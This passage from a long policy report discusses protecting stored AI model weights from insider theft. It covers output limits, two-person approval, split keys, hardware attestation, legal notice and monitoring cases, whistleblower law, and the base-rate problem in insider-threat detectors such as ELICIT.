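At level 4, hardware sets the limit, for example through a low-capacity cable, so an administrator cannot raise it by changing a setting. The limit also covers every connection to the outside, with a suggested total of 5% of the weights' size per year.

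Nobody could move an archive to new storage through such a connection. RAND recommends requiring approval for each full copy from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Thiergart and colleagues propose sending large transfers between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Full copies would then be rare and planned, and a monitor could check each one against its approval.

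### The two-person rule and split keys

Under a two-person rule, one custodian submits a request that names the model, the purpose and the number of copies. A second person checks that the project exists, then approves or refuses the request. If they approve it, the system opens a temporary session and records both names. RAND warns that there must be no way to bypass the second approval, such as a button that forces a change through. At level 4, changes to the interface's code also have to wait at least 24 hours so others can see and block them.

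Thiergart and colleagues also apply the rule to physical access. Even staff with the highest clearance would need a second person with them in areas that hold protected information.

Nevo's figure of 98% confidence in each employee gives a rough sense of the benefit. With 20 custodians, the chance that at least one would leak the weights is about 33%, but the chance that at least two would is about 6%. Those two would also have to find and trust each other, which lowers the risk further, though a friendship or shared grievance raises it. The rule depends on approvers reading what they approve, which is easier with 40 requests a year than 40 a day.

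Splitting the decryption key enforces the rule mathematically. In Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, named after the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the developer chooses a random number a and calculates each holder's share:

share(x) = K + a × x (mod p)

Here K is the key, x is the number of the share, and p is a prime number larger than the key. "Mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Any two shares determine the line that all the shares lie on, so any two holders can recover K. One share gives no information about K, because every possible key is consistent with it for some value of a.

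For example, let K = 7, a = 5 and p = 11. The first two holders receive 1 and 6. They subtract 1 from 6 to get a, which is 5, then subtract 5 from the first share to get −4, which equals 7 modulo 11, the value of K.

A third share protects the archive against accidents. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share over some period. If recovering the key requires both of two shares, the chance of losing the key is almost 10%. If it requires any two of three, the chance falls to about 0.7%. RAND's level 5 bars any other way of recovering keys, which would be dangerous for a developer that has promised to preserve its old models.

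The holders still have to combine their shares on some machine, and whoever controls that machine could take the whole key.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation addresses that weakness by making a machine prove what software it is running before it can receive the key. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing environments, released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how the exchange works:

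1. A protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, the service that controls the decryption key.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the conditions require it, produces evidence that ties the challenge to a measurement of the running program and a temporary transport key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is recent.
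4. If everything matches the conditions that the model's builder signed, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can use it. Otherwise it sends no key.

OPAQUE designed the standard for developers whose customers run the weights on their own machines. A developer could use the same exchange to protect an archive from its own staff. A storage administrator who took the encrypted file would then have no approved machine to open it on.

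Evidence that the system works is still limited. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite includes 91 checks, but they use synthetic certificates and skip cryptographic verification of the graphics chip, so they test only the program's logic, not the hardware. A valid signature also doesn't rule out that an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this kind.

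Physical attacks are a particular concern with insiders, because data centre staff can touch the machines. RAND specified in 2024 that hardware protecting weights in use should resist physical attack, and noted that graphics chips at the time did not. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues reported that manufacturers still excluded physical attacks from the threats they design against, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied on a separate processor for some of their protection.

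### Developers' promises and legal duties

Some developers publicly promise to secure weights against insiders and criminals, while others have made no public security commitments, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that several have promised insider controls specifically for proprietary and unreleased weights.

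The value of such a promise depends on whom the developer counts as an insider. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. In its 2025 security standard for a level called ASL-3, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had no access to systems that process model weights and could not request it. The standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who had lasting access or could request temporary access.

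Despite the names, the distinction was based on access, not skill. A researcher who could request time on those systems counted as a sophisticated insider, however inexperienced, while a log administrator with no access to the weights counted as basic. The promise therefore did not cover most of the people who could copy a stored model.

One critic argued that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, which promised protection from corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's weights also ran in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an executive at one of those companies could in principle send staff to the machines. The critic and others they had consulted had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own employees and perhaps its contractors.

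An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope, citing a US government definition of insiders as people with authorised access. The employee thought the exclusion was reasonable because Anthropic had its own reasons to keep the group with access small and vetted, and because the main concern with models at that level was terrorists acting alone or in small groups. The critic estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. Both thought such a theft was unlikely, and the employee promised to argue for clearer wording.

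The broader definition fits the danger better, since a technician with access can do the same damage whichever company employs them. But it also makes the exclusion much larger. Anthropic has since acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses one lab's security as the starting point for a safety analysis. The lab limits outbound data from employees' devices, requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, and shortens privileged users' sessions. It designed these controls to stop unsophisticated insiders and left sophisticated ones out of its threat model.

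At OpenAI, the dispute concerns how widely the company shared its research. Some staff raised security concerns before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in the November 2026 Reuters report that NDTV carried. The company stored most of its code in a single repository and used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

Broad permissions help outsiders too. Hacktron AI, a security firm, said that in July its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI said it had since taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

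OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. If so, the staff's accounts are evidence of loose control over code and research notes, but they don't show how well OpenAI protects stored weights. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". The pressure to move fast should be weaker in an archive, because a day's delay in opening a retired model rarely delays a new one.

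The law so far sets broad duties. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, California's SB 53 requires a developer to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It also requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show compliance, and the code includes insiders among the threats their security must address.

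### What these controls leave to a monitor

Supporters of monitoring can accept all these controls and still object that each one leaves somebody to watch.

| Control | What one custodian can no longer do alone | What a monitor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage | Keep a convenient extra copy | Backups, and copies older than the central store |
| Hardened interface | Read the weight file directly | The purpose of each run, and changes to the interface's code |
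| Output limit | Send a whole model over the network | Approved exceptions, and physical media |
| Two-person rule | Approve their own request | Whether approvers examine requests, and pairs who always approve each other |
| Split key | Decrypt the weights | Each use of the key, and the replacement of shares when holders leave |
| Attestation | Open the weights on an unapproved machine | Changes to the approved software, and visits to the machines |

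Key holders and log administrators are the hardest to remove from this list, because someone has to issue new shares of a key when a holder leaves, and someone has to keep the record of who approved what. Level 4 sends the log through a one-way connection to a separate network, so nobody on the original system can edit it. This reduces the log administrator's power, but the separate network also needs an administrator.

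Unapproved model runs are also hard to prevent with permissions alone. A researcher can run a model through a text interface without removing any weights from the store, so a reviewer still has to compare the run with its stated purpose.

The strictest access plans keep monitoring and often increase it. Thiergart and colleagues would monitor staff more closely as their access grows. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* recommends controlling privileged users' access, establishing a baseline of normal behaviour and separating duties, and treats each as a separate practice. RAND's level 3 includes automated searches for unusual activity and extensive screening every six months for employees with access to weights.

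RAND also cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. Access controls would not have recorded those observations. The figure doesn't show how often people notice similar behaviour in innocent colleagues, so it is stronger evidence for having a way to report concerns than for acting on them.

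Restricting access makes monitoring easier. At level 4, every communication with the weight store must match one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert. A hardened interface keeps that set small, so the monitor can compare each access with the system's purpose.

At Level 3, RAND also recommends that developers tell employees, as a deterrent, that their interactions with the weights are monitored. A custodian who knows this may still not know whether running an old model for a colleague is allowed.

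## The case for written rules and limits on surveillance

If no rule covers running an old model for a colleague, a custodian who does so cannot tell whether a reviewer will later see it as ordinary help or a warning sign. Labour lawyers blame the employer for that uncertainty, because people can obey only the rules they know and the employer could have written one. On this view, a developer should tell custodians what they may not do and what it monitors, and punish only breaches of the announced rules.

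Civil-liberties groups object to the monitoring itself. Software that measures departures from a baseline flags people for behaving differently from their colleagues, perhaps because they work at night while a child sleeps or keep returning to old models that others no longer use. These people have to explain themselves even though they have broken no rule, and their colleagues learn that it is safer to behave like everyone else. Whistleblower advocates have a more serious fear, that managers will use the logs as a pretext to punish dissent. An employee collecting evidence that managers misreported a safety test will also show unusual activity, which those managers can then cite as the reason for the punishment.

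### Fair notice and Daugherty's seven tests

Many US union contracts allow dismissal only for "just cause" but leave the phrase undefined. Arbitrators, the private judges whom employers and unions appoint to settle disputes, have given it a meaning case by case. Carroll Daugherty developed the best-known version in awards issued between 1964 and 1972, according to AFGE Council 222's *Arbitrator Daugherty’s Seven Tests of Just Cause*. The questions that Daugherty (1966), in *Appendix to Arbitrator Daugherty’s decision in Enterprise Wire Company*, put to an employer were, in short:

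1. Did the company warn the employee of the likely disciplinary consequences of the conduct?
2. Did the rule relate reasonably to running the business safely and efficiently, and to what the company could expect of the employee?
3. Did the company try to find out, before punishing anyone, whether the employee had broken the rule?
4. Was that investigation fair and objective?
5. Did it produce substantial evidence of guilt?
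6. Has the company applied its rules and penalties evenly to all employees?
7. Did the penalty fit the seriousness of the offence and the employee's record?

A "no" to any one question normally meant that the employer lacked just cause. The first question concerns notice, and Daugherty interpreted it strictly. The company must actually have communicated the rule and the penalty, orally or in writing. A policy that sits unread in a shared folder might not count as notice.

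Daugherty made an exception for conduct so serious that any employee should know it is wrong, and gave theft of company property as one example. A custodian who copies a model to sell it therefore can't claim lack of notice. Notice matters for less obvious acts that a conscientious employee could do in good faith, such as keeping a spare copy on a faster server, running a retired model to settle an argument, or deleting an old checkpoint to free disk space.

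In his notes to the seventh question, Daugherty said an employer may consider an employee's past offences when setting the penalty, but may never use them to decide whether the employee committed the latest one. Behaviour analytics can compare a read with someone's usual working pattern without breaking that principle, because a habit isn't an offence. Raising a custodian's risk score because of an old reprimand comes much closer to breaking it.

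Montana Department of Labor & Industry's *Just Cause* describes the seven tests as a former gold standard that has become a set of guidelines, and most arbitrators no longer insist on all of them. Labor Notes' *Time to Update the Union Handbook on ‘Just Cause’* criticises Daugherty from the union side for expecting employees to obey even unreasonable rules, unless their safety or integrity is at stake. The article's replacement list still begins with fair notice.

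A larger limitation is that most custodians at AI developers probably couldn't enforce the seven tests. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means that the employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't prohibit, and few custodians are likely to have a union contract. A developer could still adopt the tests as a standard of fairness.

### Van Buren and the misuse of permitted access

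The US Supreme Court faced a similar question about criminal law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had valid access to a licence plate database, but his department allowed searches only for police work. An acquaintance secretly cooperating with the FBI offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate, and he ran the search. A jury convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer-crime statute.

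The CFAA punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", which it defines as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Van Buren v. United States turned on the word "so". The government argued that it covered the circumstances of the search, including its purpose. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that it referred to the method just described in the definition, using a computer that the person may access. Under that reading, the test is whether the person could obtain the information through that computer at all. Van Buren could, so his corrupt purpose did not make the search a crime under this statute.

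Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Someone either may or may not enter a computer system, and the same is true of each file or database within it. The government's reading would in effect let each employer's handbook set the limits of criminal law. Barrett pointed out that many employers reserve work computers for business, so under that reading an employee who used one to send a personal email or read the news would commit a federal crime.

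Five justices joined Barrett's opinion, and two joined Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 19-783*). Thomas relied on ordinary ideas about property, under which a valet who may park a car may not take it for a joyride. The comparison fits a custodian who runs a stored model for fun fairly well, but the dissent leaves the worry about handbooks unresolved, since most people know the limits of a valet's permission and far fewer could recite their employer's computer policy.

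The Supreme Court left open whether a written policy can make access to a computer unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, required a technical barrier in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*. One employee of a debt-collection firm had asked another to use her work computer, against company policy. Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025) reports that the judges found no violation without evidence of "code-based hacking", because both employees had legitimate access to the firm's systems. Mondaq's *Gates Down* quotes the judges' comparison of the firm's policies to road signs beside an open gate.

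The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm's Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026). The ruling therefore stands in the Third Circuit but doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

A custodian with standing permission to load a retired model probably would not commit this federal crime by loading it for an unapproved reason, at least in that circuit. But stealing a copy of the weights could violate trade-secret law, even if the custodian had permission to read the file. The Third Circuit held that passwords were not trade secrets because they lacked independent economic value, an argument that would be hard to make about a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

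Van Buren also leaves employers free to discipline staff. According to IPWatchdog's *Third Circuit Narrows Scope of CFAA and DTSA Claims Against Former Employees* (2025), the Third Circuit noted that employers can still sue for breach of contract, fraud or negligence. A contract claim requires a term that the employee broke, so a developer's claim is weaker if it never wrote down its limits on running old models. Withdrawing standing access, as supporters of strict access control recommend, would also make criminal liability clearer, because a custodian would then have to bypass a restriction to gain access.

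### Bărbulescu and the limits on monitoring

Custodians can have written rules about what not to do and still not know who is watching them. The European Court of Human Rights addressed that problem in a case about a Romanian sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu. The Court hears claims that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 8 protects private life and correspondence.

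The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) describes a company that banned personal use of its computers. Bărbulescu, an employee, had signed a copy of the rule. In July 2007 the company circulated another notice, warning that it would carefully monitor and punish misconduct. From 5 to 13 July it recorded his Yahoo Messenger conversations in real time. On the last afternoon, managers showed him charts on which his internet activity exceeded his colleagues', a simple peer-group baseline. He said he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later they produced 45 pages of his messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate. The company dismissed him on 1 August.

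The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but in 2017 the Court's Grand Chamber decided by 11 votes to six that they had failed to protect his rights. It held that knowing about the ban on personal use did not amount to notice of monitoring. The employer had to warn him before monitoring began, and he did not appear to have known its nature and extent or that managers might read his messages. A Romanian court had offered justifications such as protecting trade secrets, but the Grand Chamber dismissed them as theoretical because nobody suggested that he had put any secrets at risk.

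The judgment lists six factors that national courts should weigh. They concern the monitoring of communications, but a developer can apply them to an archive of weights.

| Factor in the judgment | How it could apply to stored weights |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Tell custodians that the system records every read, run and use of a key, and say when anyone may examine their messages |
| Extent of the intrusion | Limit review to archive activity, and limit who sees the results |
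| Legitimate reasons, with weightier ones for reading content | Name the risk, such as the loss of a model held back as unsafe |
| Less intrusive alternatives | Check the approval ticket and ask the custodian before opening any email |
| Consequences, and use for the declared aim | Do not turn security logs into a measure of productivity |
| Safeguards for the employee | Bar access to the content of messages unless the custodian had warning of it |

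The Court also wanted employees to be able to challenge the monitoring before a judge.

Access logs meet this test fairly well, because a record that someone opened a 2023 model reveals little about their private life, and preventing an irreversible loss is a concrete aim. Searching a custodian's chats for signs of resentment would need a much stronger reason. RAND's level 4, which combines travel records, unusual meetings and the content of communications, would be the hardest to justify.

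Six judges dissented. They found it hard to see how Bărbulescu could have reasonably expected privacy, and they thought the majority had focused too narrowly on the employment courts when civil and criminal law also protected him. The European Court of Human Rights (2020) explained in a published Q&A that the majority's judgment still allows employers to monitor communications and dismiss people for private internet use if adequate safeguards exist. EDRi, a European digital-rights group, interpreted the judgment the same way in *Human Rights Court sets limits on right to monitor employees* (2017).

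European Union law also binds employers directly. The General Data Protection Regulation requires them to tell staff what personal data they collect and why, and to collect no more than they need for that purpose. It also restricts letting software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, so a developer generally could not dismiss a custodian based on a behaviour score without human judgement. The EU's AI Act bans most software that infers employees' emotions at work.

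US law on workplace monitoring is looser than European law. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but it makes exceptions for consent and for some ordinary business uses, and employers commonly obtain consent through their handbooks. New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to give notice of electronic monitoring. California's privacy law requires larger companies to tell employees what personal information they collect. A developer with staff in both the US and Europe may find it simpler to give everyone the fuller notice that European law requires.

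### When a whistleblower resembles a thief

Suppose a researcher who is allowed to restore frozen weights suspects that her company's safety report misdescribes a model the company held back from release. She loads the model on a Sunday, repeats the tests, saves the answers and sends them to a lawyer. She has no approval ticket, because the manager who approves tickets also signed the report. The hour, the model and the destination are also unusual, so almost everything a monitor records would point to misuse.

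A developer's written rules should treat removing model weights and keeping evidence of a danger separately. Someone reporting a danger seldom needs to take the model, so a developer can forbid everyone to remove weights without forbidding them to keep evidence. A thousand test answers kept as evidence take up a few megabytes, while the weights take up terabytes.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*, protects some of the people in this position. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers of frontier models may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's safety and transparency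 rules. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and covered colleagues with power to investigate or correct the problem, but does not list journalists as recipients.

A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Because those incidents include some harmful thefts of weights, a custodian who guards the archive has a good argument for being covered, but a researcher who only borrows old models may not. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves intact.

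Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that protected reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Luskin (2025) criticizes the act overall in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with providing a secure channel and reminding employees of their rights.

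These provisions protect the report, but they contain no clause about how the employee gathered the evidence, which is what an access log records. Other laws partly fill this gap. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so it would not cover a danger that is legal. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further and shields people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The scope of computer-crime law therefore matters to whistleblowers too.

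No equivalent federal statute exists for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and PolicySoup still listed it in committee in July 2026. The bill would prohibit employers from punishing people who report AI violations or "AI security vulnerabilities", which it defines in terms of security failures or lapses. A custodian who warned that too many people could copy stored weights would seem to be protected.

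*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, counts 22 groups behind the bill and argues that the restrictive non-disclosure and severance agreements AI companies allegedly use deter disclosures to the government. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judge that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong legislation. They warn that it could leave out contractors who test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws such as SB 53.

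### What monitoring does to the people monitored

Opponents of surveillance also claim that it can cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Thiel, Bonner, Bush and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, first surveyed more than 100 US employees. Monitored employees were more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property and stealing equipment. The survey cannot show whether the monitoring or the rule-breaking came first, because employers may monitor workplaces that already have problems.

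The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They told half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat on a task. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. The researchers' explanation is that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave judgments of right and wrong to whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among employees who thought their employer treated them fairly.

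Later pooled results show the same pattern, but the effect is much weaker. *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples and found a correlation of about 0.09 between monitoring and harmful conduct at work, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in that conduct between employees. Monitoring was also associated with slightly more stress and slightly less job satisfaction. Another meta-analysis from that year, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, though staff had better attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive.

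Much of this research concerns employers who track output, and cheating on a short task is very different from stealing a model. The research gives little reason to expect that logging two archive reads a year will lead a custodian to steal the weights. The findings are more relevant to continuous surveillance of messages and movements, which could reduce goodwill among the employees a developer relies on to report real concerns.

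### Suspicion of foreign nationals

Employers suspect some employees more than others. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes how OpenAI trains staff to expect spies who offer money, listen in cafes or attempt seduction. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. The leading developers employ many foreign nationals, and much of the field's top talent comes from China. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies a security vulnerability.

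Foreign espionage is a real danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and giving them to China. Governments can also threaten employees' relatives who still live under their control. But nationality is a poor substitute for evidence about conduct. A jury found that Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had spied for Saudi Arabia, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. He was a US citizen, so screening for foreign passports would not have flagged him.

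Selective checking can also produce figures that seem to justify it. Suppose that eight of the invented archive's 20 custodians are foreign nationals and that all 20 are equally likely to misuse the weights. If reviewers examine every read by the foreign nationals but only a quarter of the citizens' reads, they will on average catch eight foreign nationals for every three citizens. Foreign nationals would then make up 73% of the people caught but only 40% of the custodians, and a manager who saw only the first figure might tighten the checks on them.

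A precedent from universities suggests the harm this can do. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, a pool from which AI developers also recruit. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022. For most of that time, the Justice Department was running its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that lasted from 2018 to late February 2022. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 42% were afraid to conduct research. The respondents were volunteers, so the true shares may be lower.

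US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, though export controls and government contracts can require limits on foreign nationals' access. Where no such requirement applies, a developer can avoid most of the risk of discrimination by reviewing every custodian's reads against the same rules.

The arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer at OpenAI, will test how well the industry avoids judging a whole group by one person's case. Alfozan's lawyer said that the allegations were "wholly out of character" and that prosecutors had charged him only with violating a federal recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government. One security consultant told the Journal, without giving evidence for the number, that catching one person means "half a dozen" more are out there.

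### The security side's reply

Security specialists answer that if a developer may act only on rules it has announced, thieves can exploit anything those rules leave out. No one writing the rules can foresee every new storage tool or every task that a custodian might give an AI agent. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Journal that checking someone's identity and then trusting what they do can miss threats that develop over time.

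A short general rule addresses much of this objection. A developer can announce that nobody may copy, run, alter or delete stored weights, or give anyone else access, without an approved ticket. This rule covers tools nobody has invented yet, and everyone can understand it. The developer would have to apply it consistently. Under Daugherty's sixth question, a company that has not been enforcing a rule must tell everyone before it starts to do so. It is harder to say whether settled custom can substitute for a written rule.

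Giving notice also requires the security team to reveal less than it may fear. Neither Daugherty nor the European Court asked employers to publish the score that triggers an alert. Custodians need to know what the system records, who reads those records and what they must not do. If a monitor flags access that no rule covers, the reviewer can ask what it was for without punishing the custodian, and the developer then writes the missing rule.

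The security side proposes to protect whistleblowers by having a separate team receive their reports. The analysts who study access logs could not search that team's messages or see who contacted it. This works well in a large company, but an archive offers little anonymity. If a report describes how a held-back model behaved and only three people have ever loaded that model, the archive's managers can guess who wrote the report from the access log alone.

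A reporting channel outside the company, such as the attorney general's office under SB 53, reduces that risk while the authorities investigate. Inside the company, someone the report does not accuse should review the custodian's reads. A general ticket rule also helps, because a developer that has enforced it against everyone has a far better chance of proving, as SB 53 would require, that it would have disciplined the custodian even without the report.

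## How often a flagged access turns out to be misuse

Supporters of behavioural monitoring cite tests in which detectors caught more than 80%, and sometimes more than 90%, of the malicious activity. Critics answer that misuse is so rare that most alerts will still flag innocent people.

A detection rate is the share of misusers whom the monitor flags. An investigator resolving an alert wants to know the share of flagged people who are misusers, which also depends on the base rate, the proportion of people with access who misuse it.

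### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let M stand for misuse, I for innocence and A for an alert, and let P(A|M) mean the probability of an alert given misuse. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation once an alert has appeared:

P(M|A) = P(M) × P(A|M) / P(A)

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / P(A)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(A), the overall chance of an alert:

P(M|A) / P(I|A) = [P(M) / P(I)] × [P(A|M) / P(A|I)]

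The odds of misuse after an alert equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often an indicator appears with misuse than without it. For a monitor's alert, this ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. The probability of misuse is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, one of whom is misusing their access, and its monitor flags 90% of misusers and 1% of innocent people. The monitor will flag about ten innocent people on average and has a 90% chance of flagging the misuser, so a flagged person has about an 8% chance of being the misuser. The same result follows from the likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the odds that a person is the misuser from 1 to 999 before an alert to 90 to 999 after one.

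If the monitor caught every misuser, the 8% would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise the 8% to 47%, and cutting the rate to 0.01% would raise it to 90%.

An 8% chance of misuse is about 80 times the original chance of one in 1,000, and the monitor has narrowed 1,000 people to 11. That makes an alert useful as a reason to look more closely, but a manager who treated it as proof would be wrong about 11 times out of 12.

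The likelihood ratios of independent indicators multiply. If a second indicator with a ratio of 10 appeared for the same person, the chance of misuse would rise from 8% to 47%. As with the scores for unusual reads, multiplying is valid only if the two indicators have separate causes.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. Ignoring that imbalance is the base-rate fallacy.

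Axelsson imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, 58% would be real. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% would be real.

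Axelsson worried about how false alarms affect the person who answers them. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people no longer trust a device by the time half its alarms are false. He acknowledged that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. He also assumed two intrusions a day, which he defended as reasonable because real figures were hard to get.

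*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting suits misuse that continues for weeks, but it works poorly for weights because a custodian can copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour on a fast connection.

### ELICIT and the search for people outside their duties

Maloof and Stephens (2007) built *ELICIT*, a system to find employees who look at documents they are allowed to open but don't need for their work. They collected 284 days of traffic on a large company's internal network and turned it into more than 91 million events, such as reading, printing or searching for a document. They added each user's job description, department and projects, and inferred from email traffic who worked with whom.

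ELICIT's 76 detectors each looked for one kind of behaviour, such as a search for a sensitive term or an unusual number of documents opened in 15 minutes. A Bayesian network combined their alerts into a threat score between 0 and 1. Three experts on insider cases supplied much of the system's likelihood ratios by estimating how often malicious and innocent employees would show each behaviour. They found these probabilities easy to estimate for simple rules but hard for statistical detectors.

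A red team, which played the attacker with the organisation's permission, wrote scenarios inspired by public spy cases and carried out five of them. An intermediary inserted the activity into a month of ordinary data and told the researchers only the month. The researchers dropped two of the eight runs because a settings error had kept their traffic from the sensors. In the remaining six, ELICIT flagged the insider on 16 of 19 active days, a detection rate of 84%. It also flagged an average of 23 of the 1,548 people active each working day, a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

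These figures give a high likelihood ratio, about 56, but the monitor scores everyone again every day. Suppose the company had one insider who was active on five days of a 250-day working year. ELICIT would produce about 5,750 false flags that year and four true ones, so roughly one flag in 1,400 would be correct.

Ranking people by score worked much better than using a threshold. The insider had the highest score in the company on 12 of the 16 successful days and the second highest on three more. An analyst who checked only the top two people each day would have caught the insider on 15 of the 19 days, with about 500 checks a year. About one check in 130 would have found the insider. The cutoff looks good partly because it was chosen using the same results it was tested on, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

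Administrative staff were 10% of users but accounted for 39% of the false alarms, because their work involves a lot of activity across departments. That works out to about 6% of them being falsely flagged on an average day, compared with 1% of everyone else. If the detection rate was the same for both groups, an alert on an administrative staff member had a likelihood ratio of about 14, compared with more than 80 for other staff. Storage administrators at an AI developer also work across many projects, so a monitor tuned to the whole company may be least informative about them.

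The only scenario ELICIT missed entirely is the one most similar to weight theft. A red-team member took proprietary software from an internal repository, and the researchers had written no detectors for that server because they had concentrated on documents. A developer could make the same mistake by buying a monitor built for email and office files and assuming it covers the weight archive.

The detection rate of 16 days out of 19 also comes from a small sample. If the days were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 97%, but they were not, because they came from only six runs. Maloof and Stephens argued that organisations guarding national secrets would accept more false positives than most, given the harm a miss could cause, and that ELICIT gave analysts enough context to clear innocent people quickly.

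### The DARPA study on a real corporate network

DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a larger test, reported in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013). The researchers used records from about 5,500 people at a business they could not name. Commercial software on each workstation recorded logins, file use, emails, messages, printing and web browsing, which came to about 1,000 actions per person per day.

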